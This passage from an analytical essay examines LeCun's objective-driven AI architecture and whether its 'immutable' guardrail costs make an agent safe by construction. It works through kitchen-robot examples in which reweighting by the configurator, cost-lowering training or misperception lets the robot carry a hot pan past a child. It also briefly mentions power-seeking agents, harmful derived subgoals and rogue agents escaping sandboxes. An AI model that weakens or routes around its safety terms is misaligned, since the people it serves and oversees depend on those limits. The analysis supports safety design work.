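LeCun's paper proposes letting the policy supply the starting plan for a Mode-2 search. He suggests this to save time, but it is also a suitable fix here. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat until there is a full plan. The actor then adjusts the whole sequence to lower the predicted cost. The kitchen robot would start with plan A, but the search would now count plan A's predicted cost of 9 against it. A short gradient search might still fail to get from A to B, because the routes go round opposite sides of the kitchen. The search should therefore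 also start from a few other plans.

Another repair is to check each reflex before the robot acts. The world model would predict the result of the policy's action, the cost module would score that result, and a high score would make the robot stop or plan. LeCun's account of Mode-1 doesn't include this check. It includes an optional one-step prediction, but the agent uses it to correct the world model, by comparing the prediction with what happens next.

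Checking only one step ahead may reveal a danger too late. If plan A reaches the child at its third step, the robot will notice the danger only after taking two steps towards the child. Predicting three steps ahead would reveal the danger at the start, and would take three predictions instead of the 45,000 in a full search. The robot would also need a safe alternative, since stopping beside the child while holding a hot pan may not be safe.

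### Judging proposals

Liu and colleagues tested how well a world model can judge plans that it didn't help to optimise. From each of 300 starting states in the simulated maze, they executed eight plans from gradient search, eight from recorded data, and eight from a network trained to propose actions for a given goal. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the plans perfectly.

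| Source of plans | Rank correlation | Model picked the best plan | Average optimism | True error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded data | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking was useless for plans optimised by gradient search. It was informative, but far from reliable, for plans from the other two sources. The recorded plans had the largest true error because the researchers matched them to the current state but not the goal.

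The CriticJEPA planner generates proposals at every layer and uses the frozen world model to choose among them. Across three world models in the maze, this succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original gradient search and 44.7% for a single unchecked proposal. Adding five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised success to 89.1% and still used 26 times less computation than the original search.

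This is good evidence for using a world model to judge proposals, but CriticJEPA is not yet a safety check, because a safety check must be able to reject every proposal. CriticJEPA always chooses the one with the lowest cost, even if all of them are bad. For example, a network trained in an empty kitchen might produce eight versions of plan A, and CriticJEPA would still pick one of them.

Rejecting plans also requires more accurate scores than ranking them does. Liu and colleagues point out that if the model underestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But if a robot rejects any plan with a cost above 8, and the model underestimates every cost by 2, the robot will accept a plan with a true cost of 9.

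### The pull towards faster controllers

In some tests, having the judge check proposals did not raise the success rate. On the cube and four-room tasks, CriticJEPA's single unchecked proposals succeeded every time, while the original search succeeded about 49% of the time on the cube task and 96% on the four-room task. A developer who measured only success and speed would have little reason to keep the check.

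*INTACT* (Sun, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) goes further in this direction. Its network learns from recorded actions to turn the difference between the current state and the goal directly into movements. In its direct mode, the network doesn't compare candidates or compute a goal cost. It acts in 2.9 to 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.48 seconds for a cross-entropy search. It averaged 95.3% success on four simulated tasks, and an optional search around its plan raised this to only 96.9%.

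Bansal and colleagues' controller, LePlanner, proposes a plan, then corrects it three times using the world model's predicted states and their distances from the goal. It needs 20 predictions, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy planner, and it matched or beat that planner in every environment where the researchers compared the two. But LePlanner learned its corrections from a particular objective, so it would need retraining if engineers later added a closeness term. A cross-entropy planner would use the new term in its next plan.

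In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a world model and a policy together in a single network that can act directly or plan. When it plans, the policy supplies starting plans and a gradient search adjusts them to reduce the predicted distance to the goal, as LeCun suggested. On four tasks it averaged 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.62 for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. Across ten simulated environments, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9%. Planning this fast weakens the case for acting without the cost, because a robot could score many new plans in the time a child takes one step.

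## The configurator: who sets the weights on the fixed terms

Every score the robot gives a plan depends on weights set by the configurator, the module to which LeCun gives "executive control". These include the weights on the intrinsic terms, though training can never change the terms themselves.

### What the configurator does

The configurator takes input from every other module and alters their parameters and connections. It can route signals, switch on sub-networks and direct attention. LeCun's most concrete suggestion is that the configurator could add a few tokens to the input of a transformer, a network that processes a set of tokens (each a list of numbers) and lets every token influence the others. The added tokens would change what the network computes from the same camera image, even if its trained parameters stayed the same.

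The configurator adjusts perception to pick out what matters for the task, as people do when they look for an item in a cluttered drawer. When the agent must detect simple patterns quickly, LeCun suggests adjusting the early layers of the vision network. For tasks that depend on how objects relate, such as screwing two parts together, he would add tokens to the later layers. The configurator also adapts the world model's predictions and the actor's reflex policy.

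LeCun thinks the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost for each one. The kitchen robot's first subgoal might be "hand on the handle", and its next "pan on the table". The configurator can switch between them by changing the weights on the critic's terms or the extra tokens it gives the critic.

LeCun gives two reasons for having a configurator. It lets an agent with limited memory reuse the same circuits for one task after another, and it lets knowledge carry over between tasks. For example, what a robot learns about full pans while carrying them also helps it pour. He imagines a generic world model in which the configurator adjusts a small portion of the parameters for each task. This should take less data and computation than a separate model for every skill, but it limits the agent to one task at a time. He speculates that a brain large enough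 to hold many independent world models would not need a configurator.

### The "most mysterious" module

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the poorly understood parts of his proposal. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals that the agent can achieve one by one, but he leaves open how it could learn to do this. LeCun (2023) kept the module in slides for a talk at MIT a year later and described it in one line, as configuring the other modules for the task. Roynard cites an independent review that also found the configurator underspecified.

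Researchers have since built some of the configurator's functions separately. In Zhang and colleagues' layered planner, the upper layers supply subgoals to the lower ones. The team measured how steadily the remaining distance shrinks while an expert carries out a task, with a score of 1 meaning that it shrinks at every step. In the simulated maze, the distance to the final goal scored 0.48 in the lowest layer, while the distance to the current subgoal scored 0.94. On Push-T, the scores were 0.75 and 0.89. Subgoals therefore seem to give a planner a clearer direction, although the subgoal scores cover shorter stretches and the routes came from experts rather than the planner.

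In this kind of planner, designers fix the timing of the layers in advance. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which replaces the planner's slow search with a choice among learned proposals, describes four layers that predict in steps of 5, 10, 20 and 40 moments of simulated time. A configurator would have to divide a task by content instead, treating gripping the handle as one subgoal and crossing the kitchen as another, however long each took. *FF-JEPA* (2026) comes closer by giving LeWorldModel subgoals learned for a given task.

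*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) demonstrates a different function, configuring perception for a task. Its encoder takes a task query as well as the camera image and produces a state suited to that query. The planner encodes the goal picture under the same query, then searches for actions that bring the predicted state close to the encoded goal. But the query is an input to the system, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to look for.

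These planners also avoid the hardest part of the configurator's job, because they have no competing drives to weigh against each other.

### Immutable terms, adjustable weights

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to external modification, but also that the configurator may modulate it "to drive different behavior at different times". The caption of his cost module diagram suggests how to reconcile these statements, because it applies the word "immutable" to the individual terms, IC1 to ICk. The formula for each term stays fixed, but the configurator can change the weights in their sum, IC(s), so the cost of a given state can change.

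LeCun writes that it "may be appropriate" for the configurator to change only the weights on the intrinsic cost's terms, because more complex modulation could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would let it modify the critic much more flexibly.

This restriction has some value because a weight can't change what a term measures. As long as the closeness weight is positive, passing 20 centimetres from the child adds more to the intrinsic cost than passing at 80. Extra tokens fed into a neural cost term could reverse that order. Weights are also easy to inspect, whereas the effect of an extra token is much harder to interpret. If the intrinsic cost has ten terms, engineers can log ten weights and set an alarm for unusual values.

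But the configurator can still remove a term by setting its weight to zero, and raising the weights on the other terms enough can have the same effect. The table compares the two kitchen plans under different weights, with the child beside the short route.

| Change to the weights | Plan A (short) | Plan B (long) | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all weights at 1 | 9 | 7 | B |
| Closeness halved to 0.5 | 6 | 7 | A |
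| Closeness set to 0 | 3 | 7 | A |
| Subgoal raised to 3 | 11 | 13 | A |
| Energy use raised to 3 | 13 | 15 | A |

In each of the last four rows, the robot carries the hot pan past the child, although no fixed term has changed. Raising the subgoal weight doesn't change the intrinsic cost, and raising the weight on energy use changes it only by making another fixed term count for more. A rule that the configurator may change the intrinsic terms only by reweighting them permits all four changes.

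If u_e is the weight on energy use, u_c the weight on closeness and v the weight on the subgoal, the totals are:

Plan A = 2·u_e + 6·u_c + v

Plan B = 4·u_e + 3·v

The robot chooses plan B only if 3·u_c is greater than u_e + v. Doubling all three weights doesn't change its choice, because only their relative sizes matter. LeCun's formula also doesn't limit the weights to positive values. With a closeness weight of −1, plan A would have a total of −3, and the robot would favour getting closer to the child.

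Byrnes argues that an agent with both selfish and prosocial drives would be "torn" between them, and he sees no strong reason to expect the prosocial ones to win. Adjustable weights make this harder to settle, because even if designers wrote a good kindness term and tested it against the other drives, their tests would cover only the weights they had tried. Leventov replies that being torn could be useful, or even necessary, since a completely subservient robot could be dangerous if people with bad aims controlled it. That is a reason to keep several drives, but it also makes influence over the weights important. If telling the robot to hurry raises the subgoal weight to 3, anyone who can give it a task can override the closeness term.

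### Changing the choice without changing a weight

The configurator can also affect the intrinsic cost by changing the states that the cost scores. LeCun wants the configurator to make perception extract the information relevant to the task, because only a small part of what the agent perceives will matter. A state prepared for finding the pan might contain very little about the child. As in the earlier case of a poorly encoded child, the robot could choose plan A even if the state still contained some information about the child.

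The configurator can also influence predictions. When the future is uncertain, the agent samples several possible futures, and LeCun lists the configurator as one possible source of the settings that determine how likely each future is. He notes that basing these settings on earlier predictions biases the system towards "good" trajectories, by which he seems to mean plausible ones. In an earlier example, the closeness term averaged 0.4 when the child had a 50% chance of stepping forward. If the configurator gave that step a probability of 10%, the average would be 0.08.

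Designers could give the safety terms their own perception channel and predictor, which the configurator couldn't adjust. The paper doesn't propose this, and separate components would reduce the sharing that justifies having a configurator. They might still be worthwhile for a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest person.

### What would train the configurator?

The paper doesn't say how the configurator would learn to choose weights, and an obvious method would be dangerous. LeCun's design would let the configurator receive the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights it sets. Because the cost is a weighted sum, the gradient for each weight is simply the value of its term:

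∂C/∂u_i = IC_i(s)

Suppose engineers trained the configurator to reduce the total cost, using plan A as a training example. The gradients for the weights would be 2 for energy use, 6 for closeness and 1 for the subgoal. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step would lower the weights from 1 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. Plan A's total cost would then be 4.9 and plan B's 5.9, so the robot would switch to plan A. Closeness loses the most weight because it has the highest discomfort value. Freezing the terms prevents training from eliminating discomfort by rewriting them, but this configurator could still do so by lowering their weights.

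Engineers would probably train the configurator on a different signal, such as whether the robot completes its tasks. A closeness term makes the robot take longer routes, so this training would also tend to reduce the term's weight, unless the signal counted harm too. To count harm, someone would have to define it, which is much the same problem as writing the intrinsic cost.

A learned configurator could also make the robot safer by raising the closeness weight when a child entered the room or the robot picked up something hot. But it would have to learn this from examples in which those conditions mattered, and a safety decision would then depend on learned parameters.

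### Temporary weights with lasting effects

Changing the weights for one task can distort the critic's predictions after that task ends, because the records that train the critic store only the weighted total of the terms. If the closeness term is 0.8 and its weight is 0.5, the term adds 0.4 to the stored total. After the weight returns to 1, the critic will still predict totals based on 0.4 rather than 0.8 for similar situations until it has learned from new records.

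The critic's target moves whenever the configurator changes the weights, which undermines the argument that a fixed target constrains the critic. Engineers could fix this by storing each term's unweighted value and training a predictor for each term. The agent would then apply the current weights only when it scored a plan. This would take more memory than LeCun's triplets, though not much more if the intrinsic cost has only a few terms.

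Reflexes have the same problem. If the robot plans with the closeness weight at 0.5, it chooses plan A with the child present, and the Mode-1 policy learns to copy that choice. Restoring the weight does not change what the policy has learned.

### Bounding the weights

LeCun's remedy is to limit the configurator to simple reweighting. His account of it includes no minimum for the safety weights, no maximum for the critic's weights and no weights that the configurator can't change. Designers could add all three, but none would be enough alone.

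A floor of 1 under the closeness weight, u_c, would rule out only the second and third rows of the table. The configurator could still raise the subgoal weight, v, to 3. A cap on v would prevent that, but the configurator could still raise the energy weight, u_e, so the other intrinsic weights need caps too. With u_c at least 1, v at most 1.5 and u_e at most 1.25, plan B wins even in the worst case, with a cost of 9.5 against 10. The cost module would have to enforce these limits after receiving the configurator's weights. It would also have to bound the terms being weighted, since larger numbers from the critic could have the same effect as a higher v.

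Caps that are too tight would make the robot useless. Suppose it can also leave the pan on the stove, which adds 10 points to the subgoal term and nothing to the others. With the other weights at 1, the robot will move the pan only if v is above about 0.57 and avoid the child only if v is below 2. Here the designers have a comfortable range to choose from, but another task could have a narrower one, or none.

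Designers could also lock the weights of the safety terms and let the configurator adjust only the rest. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "immutable", and it prevents a careless instruction from turning a safety term down directly. The subgoal weight would still need a cap. Locked weights would also cause problems in tasks that need a different balance. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to touch them, and the closeness term would penalise it the whole time. Its designers would need a more precise term, perhaps one that measured the force of contact or the heat of whatever the robot was holding. Adjustable weights may appeal to designers partly because they allow cruder terms.

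Leventov's Altruism Controller, described earlier, could help detect a bad setting, such as closeness suddenly contributing half as much as usual to a plan's cost in a kitchen with a child. But the controller would then prompt the configurator to adjust the actor, which would do little good if the configurator had caused the problem by lowering the weight.

Even well-chosen bounds preserve only the trade-off that the designers wrote into the terms. If the long route were blocked and the next-best detour had costs of 7 for energy use and 5 for delay, the robot would choose plan A with every weight at 1, because plan A's total cost would be 9 and the detour's would be 12.

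### System M: a fixed controller

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) contains the closest successor to the configurator, called System M. It coordinates System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. System M works like the control software of a computer network, which controls where data goes without processing the data itself. It receives a few summary signals and switches connections between the two learning systems and a memory. It can also give the learning systems targets or internal rewards.

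The signals come in three kinds. Some measure how well the agent is learning or predicting, such as its uncertainty. Others come from built-in detectors for important events, such as an object rushing towards it. The rest come from the body and include pain and low energy. In LeCun's 2022 design, pain and hunger are terms in the cost. In this design, they also help determine what the agent does next, including whether it explores, plans or acts.

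Dupoux and colleagues propose hard-wiring System M's core policy as a fixed table that specifies when to switch. This reverses part of the 2022 arrangement, which had fixed cost terms and a flexible controller. They also list modulating rewards as one of System M's functions, and observe that animals' objectives are not fixed.

A fixed controller is easier to test than one that keeps learning, since engineers can expect the same response whenever they repeat a situation. But it can still contain a bad rule. If the table tripled the weight on energy use whenever the battery was low, the robot would choose plan A by 13 to 15 and carry the pan past the child each time.

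Designers would not write the table themselves either. In the proposed method, a set of parameters φ, comparable to a genetic code, determines System M and the starting state of the other two systems. The agent then lives a simulated life in which Systems A and B learn and System M stays fixed. A fitness function scores that life, and an outer search adjusts φ to improve the scores of later agents. People write only the fitness function and the environments. System M is therefore fixed in the same sense as the pain classifier described earlier, which is trained and then frozen. If none of the simulated kitchens contained a child, the search would not select for a controller that took children into account.

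The method would also take an enormous amount of computation, because each simulated life provides a single data point for the outer search, which may need millions. Dupoux and colleagues describe their architecture as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away. They do point to existing fragments, including a 2017 controller that learned when to simulate further and when to act on a reflex.

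They discuss risk more explicitly than the 2022 paper did for the configurator. They warn that an agent that relies on internal signals may pursue them in harmful ways, as people do in addiction, and that giving a system more freedom to learn makes it harder to guarantee that it stays aligned with its intended objectives. They suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it or constrain it. These precautions require someone outside the agent to have access to its controller. A ban on external modifications, like the one LeCun placed on the intrinsic cost, would remove that access.

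## From intrinsic cost to guardrails: the claim of safety by construction

In the 2022 paper, LeCun mentioned safety guardrails only in passing, as cost terms that a flexible configurator might make hard to control. Over the next three years he made them central to his case for the architecture, and he promised more than he had in the paper.

### How the wording changed

LeCun relied on the same idea before the paper, in a 2019 Facebook debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. They argued about whether capable machines would resist human control, and LeCun's answer depended on safeguards that designers would build in.

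*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for a talk at MIT, divided the agent's objectives into two kinds. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. A guardrail objective consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent looks for the actions that minimise both. LeCun concluded of such agents that guardrail objectives "can make them safe". Eight months later, a Harvard lecture with the same title (LeCun, 2024) added the words "by construction".

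LeCun calls both the guardrails and the intrinsic cost immutable, but they serve somewhat different purposes. Guardrails exist to prevent harm, while the intrinsic cost includes drives such as hunger, which protects only the robot.

In the 2022 diagrams, some predicted states in a layered plan had no cost. In the lectures, LeCun applies guardrail costs to every state in the plan and places guardrails at every level of planning. He says the agent can plan for either the average outcome or the worst one. In the earlier example of a child who might step either way, the closeness term is 0.4 on average and 0.8 in the worst case, so a limit of 0.5 would allow the route if the agent plans for the average outcome but forbid it if the agent plans for the worst.

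In July 2025 LeCun went further, telling the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the system he proposes "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). In the same answer he admitted that nobody has solved how to design the objectives and guardrails, though he doesn't think it is infeasible.

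### The contrast with language models

LeCun developed the claim as a criticism of large language models. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to make answers that people rate highly more likely. This makes bad answers rarer, but the model doesn't search for an answer that meets a stated objective. LeCun told Thompson that a prompt specifies an objective only weakly, because its effect depends on the model's training.

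He supports this with a formula. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The second assumption is false for a model that detects and corrects its mistakes, so the formula doesn't show that long answers must fail.

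LeCun's alternative plans the whole answer as a list of numbers. A gradient search adjusts the numbers until the task cost and the guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style are low. A language model then turns the result into words. LeCun claims in his MIT slides that minimising the cost "gives guarantees" and removes the need for fine-tuning on human ratings.

The guarantee would apply only to the planned numbers. The language model writes the words after the last guardrail check, still one token at a time, so LeCun's own formula applies to it. Engineers could encode the finished text and score it again, which would catch some of these errors. Toxicity, like pain, has no formula, so its guardrail would probably be a frozen classifier, much like the scoring networks that developers already use to fine-tune language models. The main difference would be that the agent uses the score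 to plan each answer, instead of relying on what it learned from the score in training.

LeCun has since sounded less absolute about fine-tuning. In the 2023 and 2024 slides he wrote that language models can't be made factual or non-toxic, but 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he said developers can fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers. He may think fine-tuning is enough for today's models, since he also said they are not intelligent enough to control humanity.

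### What has to be true

The claim that such an agent is safe by construction depends on five premises:

1. Every action the agent takes comes from the search.
2. The guardrails cover every serious harm.
3. The state contains the facts that the guardrails need.
4. The world model's predictions are right.
5. Nothing can weaken the guardrails.

If each of the five premises held in 99% of situations, and they failed independently, all five would hold in about 95%. LeCun's argument against language models, that small error rates compound, therefore applies to his own design too.

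The first premise is false whenever the robot acts by reflex, because a reflex skips the search. LeCun considers the second an unsolved problem, and Byrnes's critique concerns the same problem. In both lectures, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain as open problems. These problems cover the fourth premise and much of the third, because every prediction takes the state as an input.

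The fifth premise may not hold, because the configurator can adjust the weights. On AI safety forums, one critic argued that an agent whose weights keep changing has no single consistent goal, so theorems about goal-directed agents may not apply to it. Another replied that the agent still minimizes expected cost at each moment, which might be enough to make it seek power.

In the Harvard slides, LeCun writes that AI platforms must be open source, with guardrail objectives shared for safety. Open source also makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because anyone who can edit the source code can delete an immutable term. LeCun told Thompson that open platforms are safer because more people examine them and fix their bugs. That could help with the second premise, since more people would look for missing guardrails. On misuse, he says that "the Good Guys' AI police" will take down hostile systems.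 That may be true, but people would then rely on other machines for protection after somebody has removed the guardrails from one.

### Hinton's instincts and LeCun's drives

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned on CNN that people would be "history" unless AI had something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI. According to Crest Africa, LeCun's answer was to hardwire the architecture so that an AI can only take actions that work towards objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He named two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler ones such as "don't run people over".

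LeCun compared these to instincts. Evolution gave parents a drive to protect their young, and he suggested that people may care for helpless animals of other species as a side effect of that drive. The comparison makes it plausible that a few built-in drives can shape flexible behaviour without a script for every situation, but it gives less support to the claim of safety by construction. Parents with normal instincts sometimes neglect their children, even though evolution refined those instincts over a vast number of lives. Care for other species is also a lucky side effect in LeCun's example, and a designer who fixes a drive in place can't count on its side effects being kind.

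His three guardrails also differ greatly in how hard they are to specify. Engineers can express "don't run people over" in terms of distance and speed. Empathy requires a measure of how people feel, and submission requires the robot to know which people to obey and what they mean. The last two can conflict, and LeCun's reply doesn't rank them. If a parent in a hurry tells the kitchen robot to take the short route past the child, submission favours plan A and empathy favours plan B.

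Hinton returned to the subject a year later, warning that an AI pursuing the goal it was given might derive a subgoal that made it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). LeCun's architecture derives subgoals deliberately, so the warning applies to it directly. LeCun's lecture slides contain two replies: that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even in humans, and that guardrails at every level will keep the agent safe.

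The first reply misses Hinton's point, because an agent can treat people as obstacles to a goal without any desire to dominate them. The second reply does address it, because a guardrail in the upper layer could rule out a harmful subgoal before the lower layers began to work on it. But the guardrail would have to detect the harm from the upper layer's coarse description of the world, which may not include the child.

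### Turbojets and jetliners

LeCun argues more broadly that engineers make machines safe by building and improving them. In June 2023, he compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He has also written that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because reliability comes from continuous refinement.

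This seems to contradict "safe by construction", which suggests that a system is safe from the start. In his conversation with Thompson, LeCun reconciled the two by saying that the architecture would make the agent obey its guardrails, and engineers would then spend years working out their details. He expects engineers to have time for this because he thinks machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they approach human intelligence. On this account, the agent's safety depends not only on the architecture but also on engineering that nobody has done yet.

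He also told Thompson that the likelihood of some AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people is about the same as that of your next jetliner blowing up. This compares the risk from every AI system in use with the risk of a single flight. If one flight in 10 million ended in an accident and airlines operated 40 million flights a year, there would be about four accidents a year. A tiny risk per action can therefore make harm somewhere almost certain. The jetliner figure also comes from decades of flight records, and no such records exist for an agent that nobody has built.

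Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems already need testing and official approval before deployment, and that chatbots don't face such rules because their risk of major harm is small. His examples resemble aviation, but each system has a narrow purpose that regulators can test. A household robot that accepts any objective would be much harder to certify.

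The comparison's main weakness is that it ignores the agent's own search. A planner in effect tries thousands of ways to get past its guardrails, whereas a turbine blade may crack but doesn't search for a way through its casing. Repeated testing still helps, but each repair changes which plans score best, so earlier tests may not cover the plans the agent now prefers. One forum critic expected safety work on LeCun's design to resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can debug each component separately but need constant testing and redundancy to handle their interactions.

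In his slides, LeCun proposes trial and error in sandboxes as his answer to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want. Commenting on the rogue agents of 2026, he told Forlini that the sandboxes were "horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Both may be true, and building better sandboxes is an ordinary engineering task. But if leading companies can't yet contain the agents they test, anyone who wants to refine guardrails by trial and error, as LeCun proposes, faces the same problem.

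He also compares designing objectives to making laws, which people have long done for companies and governments. Legislatures amend laws when somebody finds a loophole, so this comparison supports guardrails that engineers can revise. Many laws also rely on fines, and a company may decide to pay a fine if it expects to earn more by breaking the law.

### Penalties and hard constraints

An agent can treat a guardrail in the same way. Let J(a) be the cost of a plan a apart from the guardrail, and G(a) the guardrail's score for the plan, which is higher when the plan is more harmful. A penalty adds the two:

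choose a to minimise J(a) + λ·G(a)

The weight λ sets the price of harm. A hard constraint keeps them separate:

choose a to minimise J(a), subject to G(a) ≤ limit

A plan that exceeds the limit is out of the running, however low its other costs are.

LeCun's 2022 formula uses penalties, since the intrinsic terms are part of a weighted sum. The lecture slides also use penalties, describing guardrail costs and an agent that looks for actions that minimise the objectives. In one MIT slide LeCun writes that guardrail modules "implement constraints", but he gives no limit that a plan must meet. In 2025 he began to use "subject to", the standard phrase for a hard constraint. If he meant it literally, he strengthened the design as well as the claim, but the published formulas still use penalties.

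In the kitchen example, plan A passes near the child and has a closeness score of 6 and other costs of 3. Plan B has a closeness score of 0 and other costs of 7. Suppose designers add a rule that closeness over the whole plan must not exceed 1. The table shows what happens when perception misreads plan A's closeness.

| Closeness of plan A, as the robot reads it | Total of A with all weights at 1 | Choice with a penalty | Choice with the rule |
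|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 9 | B | B |
| 3 | 6 | A | B |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | A | A |

The rule still excludes plan A if the robot misreads the score as half its true value, an error large enough to defeat the penalty. It also excludes plan A whatever weights the configurator sets, as long as it tests the unweighted score. If it tested the weighted score, a weight of 0.1 would turn 6 into 0.6 and let plan A through. The rule stops the robot from trading danger against other costs, but it still depends on accurate perception. If the robot misreads the score as 0.8, the plan passes the test and the robot carries the hot pan past the child.

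A large penalty can act like a constraint, but no single weight works for every task. The robot rejects plan A if 3 + 6λ is greater than the cost of the best alternative. If that alternative is plan B, which costs 7, λ only has to exceed two thirds. If the best alternative costs 63, λ has to exceed 10. To choose a weight that always works, designers would need to know the highest cost an alternative could have, or cap all the other terms.

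A constraint is also harder to combine with gradient search, because an abrupt rule has the same flat gradient as the battery threshold described earlier. Engineers often use a barrier instead, such as

−ln(1 − G)

for a limit of 1. This is 0 when G is 0, about 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, and it grows without bound as G approaches 1. The gradient steers the search away from the limit, and no finite reward can pay for reaching it. The search must start from a permitted plan, however, and must not take a step so large that it jumps over the barrier.

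Strict constraints also have drawbacks. If the child is hugging the robot's leg, every plan may exceed the limit, so the robot needs a fallback, such as the plan that exceeds it by the least. Two constraints can also combine to rule out every plan, as submission and empathy might. A constraint that forbids passing the child still applies when the pan is on fire and the short route leads outside.

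### Guarantees when engineers know the dynamics

Control engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will never break a rule. One common tool is a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in forbidden ones. At each step the controller may take only actions that satisfy

h[t+1] ≥ (1 − γ) · h[t]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Since h can lose at most a fixed fraction of its value at each step, it can never fall below zero if it starts above zero.

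Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a child who is standing still, so h is the distance in metres minus 0.5. At 2.5 metres, h is 2, and with γ at 0.2, h must be at least 1.6 after the next step. The robot can therefore move up to 0.4 metres closer. If its planner outputs a move of 0.6 metres, the controller replaces it with the nearest permitted move, 0.4 metres. The following step can then be at most 0.32 metres. After ten steps of the maximum permitted length, the robot is about 0.7 metres from the child.

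This guarantee does hold by construction, for any planner, however badly trained. The controller checks each action before it reaches the motors, so it covers reflexes as well as plans, which satisfies the first premise. But the proof requires engineers to know where the child is, how each action moves the robot, and that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the child walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per step and the robot can retreat by only 0.1. The first step reduces h from 2 to 1.6, which is just allowed. The second reduces it to 1.2, below the required 1.28, and no action can prevent this, so the guarantee fails while the child is still 1.7 metres away.

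Momentum makes a good h harder to write. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by at most 2 metres per second every second needs one metre to stop. If it is 0.8 metres from the forbidden zone and heading straight for it, it can no longer avoid entering, so h has to classify that state as unsafe even though the robot is still outside the zone.

### Safety filters in learned world models

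For spills, burns and other harms that have no simple equations, researchers have moved the same idea into learned world models. A latent safety filter uses the learned state, s, and a trained margin, m(s), which is positive when the state looks safe and negative when it looks like a failure. The filter then learns a value for each state:

V(s) = min( m(s), max over a of V(Pred(s, a)) )

A state's value is the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it behaves as safely as possible from then on. If the value is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter allows the planner's action if the resulting state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest known action.

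Suppose a pan is heating up and its margin is 0.5. If the robot waits one step, the margin will be 0.1, which still looks safe. But lifting the pan then would bring the margin to −0.1, because the contents keep warming briefly, and waiting longer would bring it to −0.3. The value after waiting is the better of these, −0.1. If the robot lifts the pan now, the margin stays at 0.4. The filter therefore makes it lift the pan now, even though waiting would not have caused an immediate failure.

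The wax experiment described earlier tested this kind of filter on a real robot arm, and the filter was reliable only when the robot had an infrared camera. In the simulated parking tests, the hand-written limits held in every episode, but the penalty often failed.

These are good results, but they don't support a claim of near-perfect safety. After n independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for the 288 parking episodes, and exactly calculated, it is 14% for the 20 wax trials with the infrared camera. A household robot that moved ten pans a day with a 1% failure rate would fail about once every ten days. To show a failure rate no higher than one in 10 million, the kind of standard LeCun's jetliner comparison suggests, engineers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

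Filters can allow for some of the world model's errors by treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Engineers can estimate how much error to expect by testing the model on situations outside its training data. If they sort 99 such errors from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th. This holds only if the next situation comes from the same source as the test situations. A planner that searches for low-cost plans breaks that condition because it steers towards situations where the model's errors make the predicted cost too low. Engineers would therefore have to collect the test errors from plans the planner chose, and collect them again whenever the planner changed.

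### Bengio's judge without goals

Yoshua Bengio doubts that designers should begin with an agent. His *Introducing LawZero* announces a non-profit that aims to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million, from philanthropists.

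The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. One use would be to guard other, less trustworthy agents. For each action an agent proposed, it would estimate the probability of harm and reject the action if that was too high:

reject a if P(harm | a, situation) > threshold

The threshold is a hard constraint on the probability of harm. If it were 1% and the Scientist AI estimated a 10% chance of a burn under plan A, the robot could not use plan A, however much time or battery power it would save.

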